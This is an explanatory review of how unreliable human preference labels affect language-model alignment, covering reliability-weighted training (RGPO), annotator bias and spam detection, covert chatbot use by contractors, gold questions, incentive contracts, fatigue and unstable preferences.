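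*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to language-model training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), converts each annotation into a preference for A, a preference for B or a tie, then uses the expectation-maximisation loop to estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator. An annotator's reliability q is the average of the matrix's three diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of answering correctly for each true label. A spammer, whose answers don't depend on the true label, would score about one third.

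RGPO keeps the most probable label for each pair and removes pairs whose most probable label is a tie. It then gives each remaining pair a weight. Among annotators who expressed a preference, let P be the share of total reliability held by those who chose A. The weight follows from

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

The entropy H is 0 when all annotators agree and 1 when the total reliability on each side is equal. The weight multiplies the pair's loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO). At the default λ of 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. The weighting is mild, since an evenly split pair that passes the tie filter still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

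The researchers trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on helpfulness labels from MultiPref (10,461 comparisons) and the version of HelpSteer2 that retains disagreements (11,824). The baselines gave every annotator an equal vote and used DPO, SimPO or IPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, and IPO is a variant that pushes the preference gap towards a fixed margin. On two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, AI judges compared the trained models' responses with those of older GPT-4 models. Each cell in the table gives the win rate without and then with RGPO, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

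| Training data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 49.1 | 36.9 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
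| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score in all 12 comparisons, eight of them significantly. It raised the Arena-Hard score in ten, four of them significantly. The largest gains came where SimPO had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. But all three Qwen models trained on HelpSteer2 with RGPO scored lower on AlpacaEval than Qwen without preference training.

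For Qwen with SimPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, from 69.1% to 85.4%. The length-corrected rate rose by only 7 points, so response length seems to explain part of the uncorrected gain.

Huang and colleagues also removed each component in turn, using Llama and DPO on MultiPref. Removing the pair weights lowered the length-corrected score from 38.3% to 37.5%, while removing the reliability model lowered it to 35.8%, almost the baseline's 35.6%. Most of the benefit thus came from the step that chooses labels and removes ties.

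That step discards a lot of data. Ties rose from 12% of pairs under equal voting to 29% under the reliability model on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. The researchers report that RGPO also cut training time per epoch by about 19%, as expected from training on 19% fewer pairs.

The experiments compared RGPO with a simpler filter that removed labels whose annotators had reported low confidence. The filter reached 36.1%, but it removed only 4% of annotations. A closer test would discard as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes regardless of who cast them. Without that test, we can't tell how much of RGPO's result comes from knowing which annotators are reliable and how much comes from dropping contested pairs.

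The DPO gain is also about as large as the effect of tuning λ. As λ varied from 0.5 to 3, the length-corrected score ranged from 36.1% to 39.1%, with no consistent trend.

The reliability scores are hard to check because neither dataset has an answer key. On MultiPref the scores averaged 0.646, and Huang and colleagues traced most scores below 0.4 to annotators with very few labels. A hierarchical model would have pulled those low scores towards the average.

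HelpSteer2 does not include annotator identities, so the researchers treated all annotations in the same list position as if they came from one person. The dataset drew on about 1,000 annotators, so each of the six stand-ins may combine many people. The stand-ins' scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699 and their rating habits also differed, so position evidently carried some information, but the scores do not measure the reliability of individual annotators.

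### When annotators share a bias

These methods all use agreement between annotators as evidence of accuracy. This works if annotators' errors are independent given the correct answer, which they are not when annotators share a taste.

Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs, and two annotators favor longer responses. When the longer response is better, they choose it 95% of the time. When the shorter one is better, they choose it only 30% of the time, so their overall accuracy is 62.5%. A careful third annotator is right 85% of the time regardless of length. The two who favor longer responses agree with each other on 74% of pairs, and each agrees with the careful annotator on 59%.

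Putting those rates into the three-annotator formula gives an accuracy of 85% for each annotator who likes length and 63% for the careful one, almost exactly the reverse of their true accuracies. When the two who like length choose the longer response and the careful annotator chooses the shorter one, Dawid–Skene gives a 95% probability that the longer response is better, but the shorter response is better in 75% of such cases.

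Collecting more pairs from the same three people would only make the wrong estimates more precise. The analyst couldn't detect the problem from a poor fit, because three accuracies can reproduce three agreement rates perfectly. Four annotators yield six agreement rates, which four accuracies may fail to reproduce. A misfit would suggest correlated errors, but it wouldn't show which group was right.

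Uebersax (1989) warned in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* that accuracy estimates inferred from agreement may be only upper bounds, depending on how people make their ratings. In this example, the estimates for the biased pair are far too high, but the estimate for the careful annotator is too low.

Annotators can make the same errors because items are difficult, even if they share no taste. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text, in which several annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Anthropic's annotators often failed to check dead web links, which could have a similar effect and make the few who clicked on them appear unreliable.

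An analyst who suspects a particular bias can sometimes build it into the model. If the labels are "left" and "right", a confusion matrix can't represent a preference for longer responses, because the longer response appears equally often on each side. Recoding the labels as "longer" and "shorter" lets the matrix record the 95% and the 30% separately. In this example, the errors would then be independent given the correct answer, and Dawid–Skene could recover the real accuracies from enough labels. But the analyst has to think of length first, and recoding for length does not correct for a shared preference for flattery or confident wording.

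Another option is to compare each annotator's answers with their own other answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes a reliability score based on whether a person's answers stay the same over time and under different framings and orderings. Training would then multiply each annotator's contribution to the loss by that score. A careful annotator would no longer be scored lower for disagreeing with the majority. However, someone who always prefers the longer response would also score well, so the score can't detect a consistent bias.

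Reliability models also assume that there is one correct answer. Huang and colleagues describe their hidden preference as a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct, but RGPO still scores annotators by how well they match it, so it can count a settled minority view as error. Coyne says a project must choose whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses. Removing them is easier to defend when annotators stand in for the developers' own judgement than when they are meant to represent a varied public.

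### Datasets with one label per pair

Most preference datasets don't allow any of these estimates, because no two annotators judge the same pair. If the better response is equally likely to be on the left or the right, an annotator who is right 55% of the time and one who is right 95% of the time will both choose the left about half the time. Dawid–Skene therefore cannot distinguish them, however much of this data is collected. GLAD has the same problem, and it also cannot distinguish a hard pair from a poor annotator. MACE can detect an annotator who nearly always chooses the same side, but not one who chooses at random.

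If the dataset includes annotator identities, a developer can compare each person's labels with the predictions of a reward model trained on everyone else's. Annotators don't need to have labelled the same items, because this method relies on similarity between responses, much as Crowd-BT relies on recurring objects. Shared bias is again a problem, because if most annotators favour longer responses, the reward model will too, and a careful annotator will look unreliable. Without identities, a developer can flag only individual labels that conflict with the reward model.

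## Careless, dishonest and AI-assisted annotators

Some annotators submit labels without judging the responses. They click at random, choose the same side every time, copy someone else's answers, or paste both responses into a chatbot and report its choice. The usual motive is money, since an annotator paid by the task earns more by finishing faster. Some annotators also sabotage the labels. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) quotes a contractor for various AI companies who either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response.

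### What each shortcut leaves in the labels

An annotator who clicks at random between two responses picks the wrong one half the time, whatever the responses contain. If random clickers produce 20% of the labels and all the others are correct, the flip rate is 10%. If that 20% comes instead from saboteurs who always pick the wrong response, the flip rate is 20%.

Always clicking left also produces random error if the software shuffles the sides, because the better response is then on the left half the time. Without shuffling, it produces systematic bias. If a developer compares two models and always shows the newer one's responses on the left, annotators who always click left vote for the newer model every time, and the reward model learns to favour whatever distinguishes the newer model's style.

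Copied labels repeat the original annotator's mistakes while looking like independent confirmation. Suppose one annotator is right 60% of the time, a second copies the first, and a careful third is right 90% of the time. The first two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third 58% of the time. The three-annotator formula, which assumes independent errors, then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the first two and 58% for the careful annotator.

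A chatbot's choices are usually much better than random, and may be better than a tired person's, but its errors reflect consistent biases. If it overrates long or confident answers, it does so on every pair, whichever annotator is using it. Annotators who consult the same chatbot therefore tend to agree with one another, so a latent reliability model can wrongly rate them as the best in the pool, just as it does with copiers. When annotators use a chatbot covertly, developers also pay human rates for labels that would cost far less from an AI judge they chose openly, and they don't know which labels came from a machine.

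### Scoring spammers

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, reduce an annotator's confusion matrix to one number. With two possible labels, the spammer score is

S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

For preference pairs, sensitivity is the probability that the annotator chooses the left-hand response when it is better, and specificity is the same probability for the right-hand response. An annotator who tosses a coin scores (0.5 + 0.5 − 1)² = 0, and one who always chooses left scores (1 + 0 − 1)² = 0. An annotator who is right 90% of the time on both sides scores 0.64, and a perfect one scores 1.

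The score S measures how much the labels depend on the item, which is not quite the same as accuracy. A saboteur who always picks the worse response scores (0 + 0 − 1)² = 1. The high score makes sense statistically, because a developer who knew about the sabotage could recover the correct labels by reversing every one. But a developer who ranks annotators by S alone would put the saboteur at the top, so it helps to check the sign of the sum before squaring it.

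Estimating sensitivity and specificity with a latent reliability model can give copied and chatbot-made labels high scores, for the reasons above.

Pairwise data allows another test of annotators who have made many comparisons. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) suggests correlating each annotator's choices with the estimated difference between the two items' scores. The correlation should be clearly positive for an attentive annotator, about zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who deliberately gives wrong answers.

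Other schemes also use information about behaviour. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) gives annotators half a point for a suspicious answer pattern and up to one point each for low accuracy and short working time. Annotators count as high risk at 2.5 points, the maximum, which requires a typical spamming pattern and both working time and accuracy more than one standard deviation below average. Someone who waits for a chatbot's answer would probably take too long to be classed as high risk.

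### Gold questions when answers are matters of taste

An attention check gives the annotator an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". A gold question looks like ordinary work but has a known answer. Gold questions work well for tasks such as reading a street number from a photograph, but with preferences, a careful annotator can honestly disagree with the supposed answer.

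Suppose a project gives each annotator 20 gold questions and requires at least 15 correct answers. An annotator who picks between the two responses at random passes 2% of the time. If careful annotators choose the expected response 90% of the time, 99% of them pass. If the questions are ordinary pairs on which careful annotators choose the expected response 73% of the time, 54% pass, and the project dismisses nearly half of its careful annotators.

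Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold questions need near-certain answers and must look like the rest of the work. They use a reward model to predict the preference for every pair, then choose as candidates the pairs whose predicted probabilities are furthest from 50%, which experts can then screen. On most of the six human preference datasets, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the 10% of pairs it was most confident about.

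They compared these realistic questions with explicit instructions to pick a certain option, using 90 annotators on Prolific, a recruitment platform. For each type of check, they split annotators into those who got every check right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining pairs. The gap was larger with the realistic questions. This is evidence that they are better at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones, but weaker evidence about whether they make anyone work harder.

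Gold questions chosen by a reward model's confidence are often the easiest pairs, so an annotator can pass them by skimming and still guess on the hard ones. They also reflect the reward model's biases. If it confidently scores long answers higher, annotators who prefer short ones will fail some gold questions. A chatbot should also have little trouble with pairs that a reward model scores confidently.

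### Expert checks against repeated items

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared two ways of estimating how often an annotator makes an effort. In their model, the annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. An expert can relabel a sample of the pairs, in which case

P(annotator matches expert) = (1 + c̄η) / 2

where c̄ is the average over pairs of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½). Here p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A, and p_e is the same probability for the expert. On close pairs both are near ½, so c̄ is near zero and matching the expert reveals almost nothing about effort.

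Alternatively, the company can show the annotator some pairs twice. Then

P(annotator repeats the choice) = (1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2

where δ measures how unstable a careful annotator's choices are.

The researchers calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell a fully committed annotator from one who falls short. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows the true split of opinion on every pair. If an annotator labelled 1,000 pairs a week, experts would need to check several hundred of them. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling.

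Simply counting matches takes even more checks. Suppose opinion splits 73–27 on every pair, for careful annotators and the expert alike. An annotator who makes an effort on every pair matches the expert 60.6% of the time, and one who does so on 80% of pairs matches 58.5% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes nearly 6,000 checks. With repeated items and δ at 0.1, the corresponding rates are 95% and 86%, so about 110 repeats are enough.

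This advantage depends on where the disagreement comes from. If the 73–27 split arises because people have different but settled preferences, δ is small and repeats work very well. If instead each careful person would choose A 73% of the time, they repeat their choices at the same 60.6% rate, and the advantage disappears.

The model also assumes that all careless annotators choose at random, so it overstates how well self-consistency indicates effort. Showing the same pair of responses again with the sides swapped catches annotators who always click left, because they contradict themselves every time, but annotators who always pick the longer response still pass.

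| Behaviour | Error in the labels | Gold questions | Repeated pair with sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking at random | Random | About half right | Same response half the time |
| Always clicking left, sides shuffled | Random | About half right | Never the same response |
| Always choosing the longer response | Systematic | Right when the longer one is better | Always the same response |
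| Choosing the worse response on purpose | Reversed | Nearly all wrong | Usually the same response |
| Reporting a chatbot's choice | Systematic | Usually right | Usually the same response |

### Paying for effort

Both studies then examine how to base annotators' pay on such checks. They use the principal–agent model from economics, in which an employer pays a worker whose effort it cannot observe. The annotator weighs the expected payment against the effort, and the company weighs the value of better data against the wage.

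Companies commonly pay annotators a base wage plus a bonus for passing a quality test. More checks make the test more accurate, but they also let annotators judge more precisely how little effort will pass, so annotators drift towards the pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the company's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of tests.

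If pay instead rises linearly with the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and no other contract can make it shrink faster. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size under the pass-or-fail bonus and to 25% under linear pay. These results assume that annotators can adjust their effort by any amount. Earlier work found that a pass-or-fail bonus does better when they can only choose between a few fixed levels of effort.

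A contract also pays for whatever the check measures. If a company pays for self-consistency, an annotator can earn the full bonus with very little work by always choosing the longer response. The coin-tossing model leaves that option out, so the proofs don't show that annotators would resist it.

### How common is AI use?

Cox spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that such projects can have more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches. This is good evidence that some contractors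 at a leading laboratory's suppliers use AI to do their work, but it doesn't show how many do.

The documents also describe how the companies look for AI use. The companies tell reviewers, who check other contractors' work, not to use AI detection tools because "they are not reliable", and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Reviewers must not tell people why they are suspected, since that would help them hide their AI use. Typical signs include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Most of these signs appear in written feedback, so a reviewer has much less to go on when the task is only to choose a response.

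In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for AI use among survey participants by recording their keystrokes, copying and pasting during a five-minute questionnaire about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use when someone copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Participants on both platforms had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate is little protection against AI use.

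The study had no independent confirmation of who had used AI, and writing survey answers is a different task from comparing responses. The numbers may also be out of date, because AI agents that can operate a browser on their own were not widely available at the time. Still, the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also came from closely related internet addresses, so some may have been coordinating their work or running several accounts.

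The suspected AI users took longer, a median of 607 seconds against 372 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, which 67% answered correctly, against 91% of the others, even though current chatbots got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used AI for the writing but carelessly clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. In preference work, an annotator with the same habit would attach a polished explanation to a random choice. A reviewer who spotted the chatbot's prose would still not know whether the label had the chatbot's biases or was just noise.

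Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When the researchers asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use, but the rate had already been low. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. They also found that 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question, apparently in part because some people stopped trying when they could no longer paste an answer.

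### How suggestions change honest work

Annotators who read every item can still choose different labels after consulting an AI than they would have chosen alone. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 people marked which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, shown as text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as highlights already on the screen. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

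People followed the suggestions enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. They also reported more confidence in their work, although they were no faster. On the main dataset, they averaged 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and between 66 and 91 seconds with suggestions, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed about 12% of the comprehension checks overall, with no significant difference between conditions, so checks of this kind would not have revealed the suggestions' influence.

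When Schroeder and colleagues tested models against the AI-assisted labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly, although only the labels had changed, moving closer to the models' answers. The same could happen to a reward model if annotators consult a chatbot on both the training pairs and the test pairs, since the reward model would learn the chatbot's preferences and then score higher on the test for matching them.

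### Honest annotators who look like spammers

Every filter for spammers also removes some honest annotators, and when spammers are rare, it can remove more honest annotators than spammers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators are spammers, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the honest annotators. It flags 40 spammers and 95 honest annotators.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured this problem with real annotators. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two were available and kept both multiple labels per item and the answers of known spammers. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations; the dataset's creators had identified 19 of them as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom were spammers. The researchers ranked annotators by MACE, by average kappa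 with the others, and by CrowdTruth, an agreement score that allows for ambiguous items, then removed the lowest-ranked.

On the survey, the filters removed at least as many honest people as spammers at every cut-off, so they never classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa helped a little when they removed only the worst few per cent of annotators. Beyond about 5%, every method moved the average labels further from those of the honest annotators. But 5% of the DICES annotators is about six people, so removing that many leaves at least 13 of the 19 spammers in the data.

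The filters failed partly because they target the wrong behaviour. Most of the known spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of answering at random. In a safety task, someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with others quite often, and more often than a thoughtful person with unusual views. Preference pairs are less vulnerable when their sides are shuffled, because always clicking left then produces only chance agreement, but always choosing the longer response can still look like good work.

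Filtering out inconsistent annotators also has large effects on the labels. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering therefore partly determines what gets labeled harmful, so projects that do it should compare the labels before and after.

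Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the labels, such as working time and test questions with unambiguous answers. A person with unusual but settled preferences may fail test questions based on majority taste, but should answer factual ones correctly and repeated items consistently.

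## Fatigue, haste and unstable judgements in a single annotator

An honest annotator can give different answers to the same question on different days. They may be tired or short of time, the previous item may have shifted their standards, or they may have no real preference between the two responses they are comparing. Researchers have studied these problems mostly in tasks where a person sorts single texts into categories or scores them on a scale, and have measured very little on preference pairs.

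### A long project in which agreement fell

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches between March and May. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that sets chance agreement by the number of possible labels, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

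The researchers looked for signs that the students had slipped into "autopilot", giving the same label many times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mainly because of two of the three students. This fits fatigue, but runs also get longer when the mix of labels narrows. If each label is independent of the one before, and p_k is the share of label k, the average run length is about

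1 / (1 − Σ p_k²)

The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If the tweets came in random order, an alert annotator would give the same label about 1.6 times in a row on average. A late batch with almost no positive tweets could raise that average to about 1.9 without any fatigue.

Haste explained little of the disagreement between the students. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came early, while kappa was stable. The students also labelled the tweets they disagreed about at much the same pace as the rest. The time between the first and last student's labels on a tweet predicted disagreement much better. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart.

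Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy levels and read borderline cases in the same way. But three students who reached the same tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking, even though the annotation tool hid their labels from one another. If they discussed the tweets, the early agreement was artificially high, and part of the later fall came from a return to independent work. The gaps also widened from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last, as university deadlines approached, so their effect can't be separated from that of fatigue.

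### The influence of earlier items

The items an annotator has just seen also affect how they score the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found this in three crowdsourced datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. A poor item can lower the next item's score, or raise it by making that item look good in comparison. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described this kind of contrast effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the following texts lower subjectivity scores.

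Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested the effect of question order by randomly assigning annotators to groups. They recruited 917 people to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Two of the five groups answered one question for up to 50 tweets, then went through the same tweets again for the other question. The group that judged offensive language first found it in 59.0% of tweets, while the group that judged it second found it in 54.4%. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% when it was judged first and 31.8% when it was judged second.

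The researchers say fatigue in the second pass may explain some of their results. Because their study used random assignment, it is better evidence that order affects labels than the Setswana project is, but random assignment doesn't identify the cause. Someone who has just judged a tweet for hate speech may apply a narrower definition of offensive language even if they aren't tired.

Preference pairs should be less vulnerable to some of these effects. If an irritable annotator marks everything ten points lower, the choice between two responses stays the same. A change of mood or standards alters a preference label only if it affects one response more than the other, as growing impatience with long answers would. Results from rating tasks may therefore overstate how much order affects comparisons, but they are little help in detecting changes in what annotators notice or reward.

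### Preference pairs and working conditions

Direct measurements on preference pairs are scarce. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, had five annotators make plain choices between two responses and showed them 10% of the pairs again a week later. Their self-consistency was 0.73. If that is raw agreement, it is what we would expect from people who choose their usual favourite 84% of the time. Du also reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour but does not define quality. With only five annotators as well, this is very weak evidence about fatigue. Du was also promoting a different method, based on sliders for support and opposition, which scored better on every reported measure of consistency and fatigue.

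Researchers could use MultiPref's existing timings to check whether an annotator's fast labels agree with other people's labels less often than that annotator's slow labels do. They would have to account for the difficulty of each pair, because people decide easy pairs quickly and usually agree on them.

There is more evidence of time pressure on annotators than of its effect on their labels. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Among workers who receive an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In the whole sample, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

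Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Anyone in that position has a reason to hurry when tasks arrive. However, the survey covers data work in general, and the union campaigns on these issues. The survey also records workers' opinions of the time limits, not the accuracy of their labels.

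### How tiredness could become bias

Survey researchers have found that people often satisfice, which Kern and colleagues explain as settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of weighing every option. If tired annotators do this, their errors may not be random, as errors from guessing would be. An annotator can see at a glance which response is longer or has more headings and bullet points, and can tell from a few lines which sounds more confident, but checking a factual claim takes much longer.

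A shortcut of this kind can do more damage than random guessing, even when the flip rate is the same. Suppose an annotator judges 80% of pairs correctly but is too tired to read the other 20%, and that the longer response is better half the time. If the annotator guesses at random on the unread pairs, 10% of all labels are wrong, and the errors don't favour longer or shorter responses. Always picking the longer response also makes 10% of labels wrong, but every error then favours the longer response.

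The effect on a reward model is clearest for equally good responses, which careful annotators would split evenly. With coin-tossing, annotators still choose the longer response 50% of the time, so the reward gap that best fits the labels is 0. With the shortcut, they choose it 60% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.41.

The evidence for each cue is weaker than the argument. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length and fluency among the common sources of error in preference data, since longer answers look more helpful and annotators may prefer a fluent wrong answer, but it gives no measurements. For format, the nearest evidence is that Anthropic's annotators liked dead web links, which make a response look well sourced.

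These observations don't show that annotators rely more on such cues when they are tired or rushed. An experiment could test this by giving the same people comparable pairs of responses early and late in a shift, or with and without a time limit. The worse response would be longer in some pairs, and better formatted or more confident in others. If people chose the worse response more often late in the shift, but only when it had one of these features, that would be good evidence that fatigue causes systematic bias.

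### Distress as a possible cause

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that distress could also shift preferences in a consistent direction. They use "rater state" to mean an annotator's mood, attention and self-control during the work. They hypothesize that people under sustained strain come to prefer responses that acknowledge emotion at once, validate it without conditions and delay any practical advice. The strain could come from disturbing prompts in the preference work or from other jobs the annotators do for the same vendor, such as safety labelling.

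The paper contains a hypothesis and a plan for auditing models, but no data. Its arithmetic shows why the idea would matter if it were true. If a share f of annotations comes from people in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the more validating response by δ, the overall preference becomes

p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the preference without the strain. With 20% of annotations affected and a shift of 15 points, an even split becomes 53–47 and the reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. With the policy's β at 0.1, a gap of 0.12 would make the validating response about 3.3 times likelier relative to the other. The percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

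The shift remains even if annotators' states are independent, because it is always in the same direction. If annotators at one vendor have a bad week together, their labels also provide less independent evidence. In the paper's example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much evidence as about 48 independent annotators.

The most direct of the five proposed tests would check whether an annotator's preference for responses that validate the user grows with exposure to distressing content. This requires records that only developers and vendors hold. The other four tests examine the trained models. One, for example, would check the hypothesis's prediction that extra validation appears mainly on prompts about trauma or loneliness and much less on neutral questions.

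That pattern would be weak evidence, because it would also appear if a developer's guidelines required warmth towards distressed users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list intentional design among the alternative explanations. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little from preference ranking.

### Different scores for the same content

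Some answers may be unstable because the person has no settled opinion, rather than because of fatigue or distress. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes, because the person answers without having an opinion. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

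In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both in PRISM's scores for responses and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets use 100-point scales. Annotators rarely see the same item twice, so the researchers searched for near-repeats. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then paired prompts with similar numbers that the same annotator had scored. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart.

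| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same annotator | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These rates overstate how unstable the annotators were. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the rest, the annotator scored two different answers to the same question and may have been right to score them differently. The 56.4% median probably has the same flaw. In a robustness check at the same threshold, the researchers found that 54.9% of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts were inconsistent, so the median seems to come from that larger pool.

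The PluriHarms observations all come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the annotator correctly rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

The stricter comparisons are more convincing. In each of 44 PRISM cases, an annotator gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game) at 89 and then at 15.

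Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because they could see no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a model declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the same annotator scored the reply 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, such as a score of 91 for a response that only repeated the user's words. The last looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

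The researchers acknowledge that these categories are their own interpretations. The 44 cases don't give a rate of inconsistent scoring because the analysis left out repeats with consistent scores. Context might also explain some of the differences. An annotator may give a plain greeting 100 just after seeing a broken response and 10 just after seeing several excellent ones.

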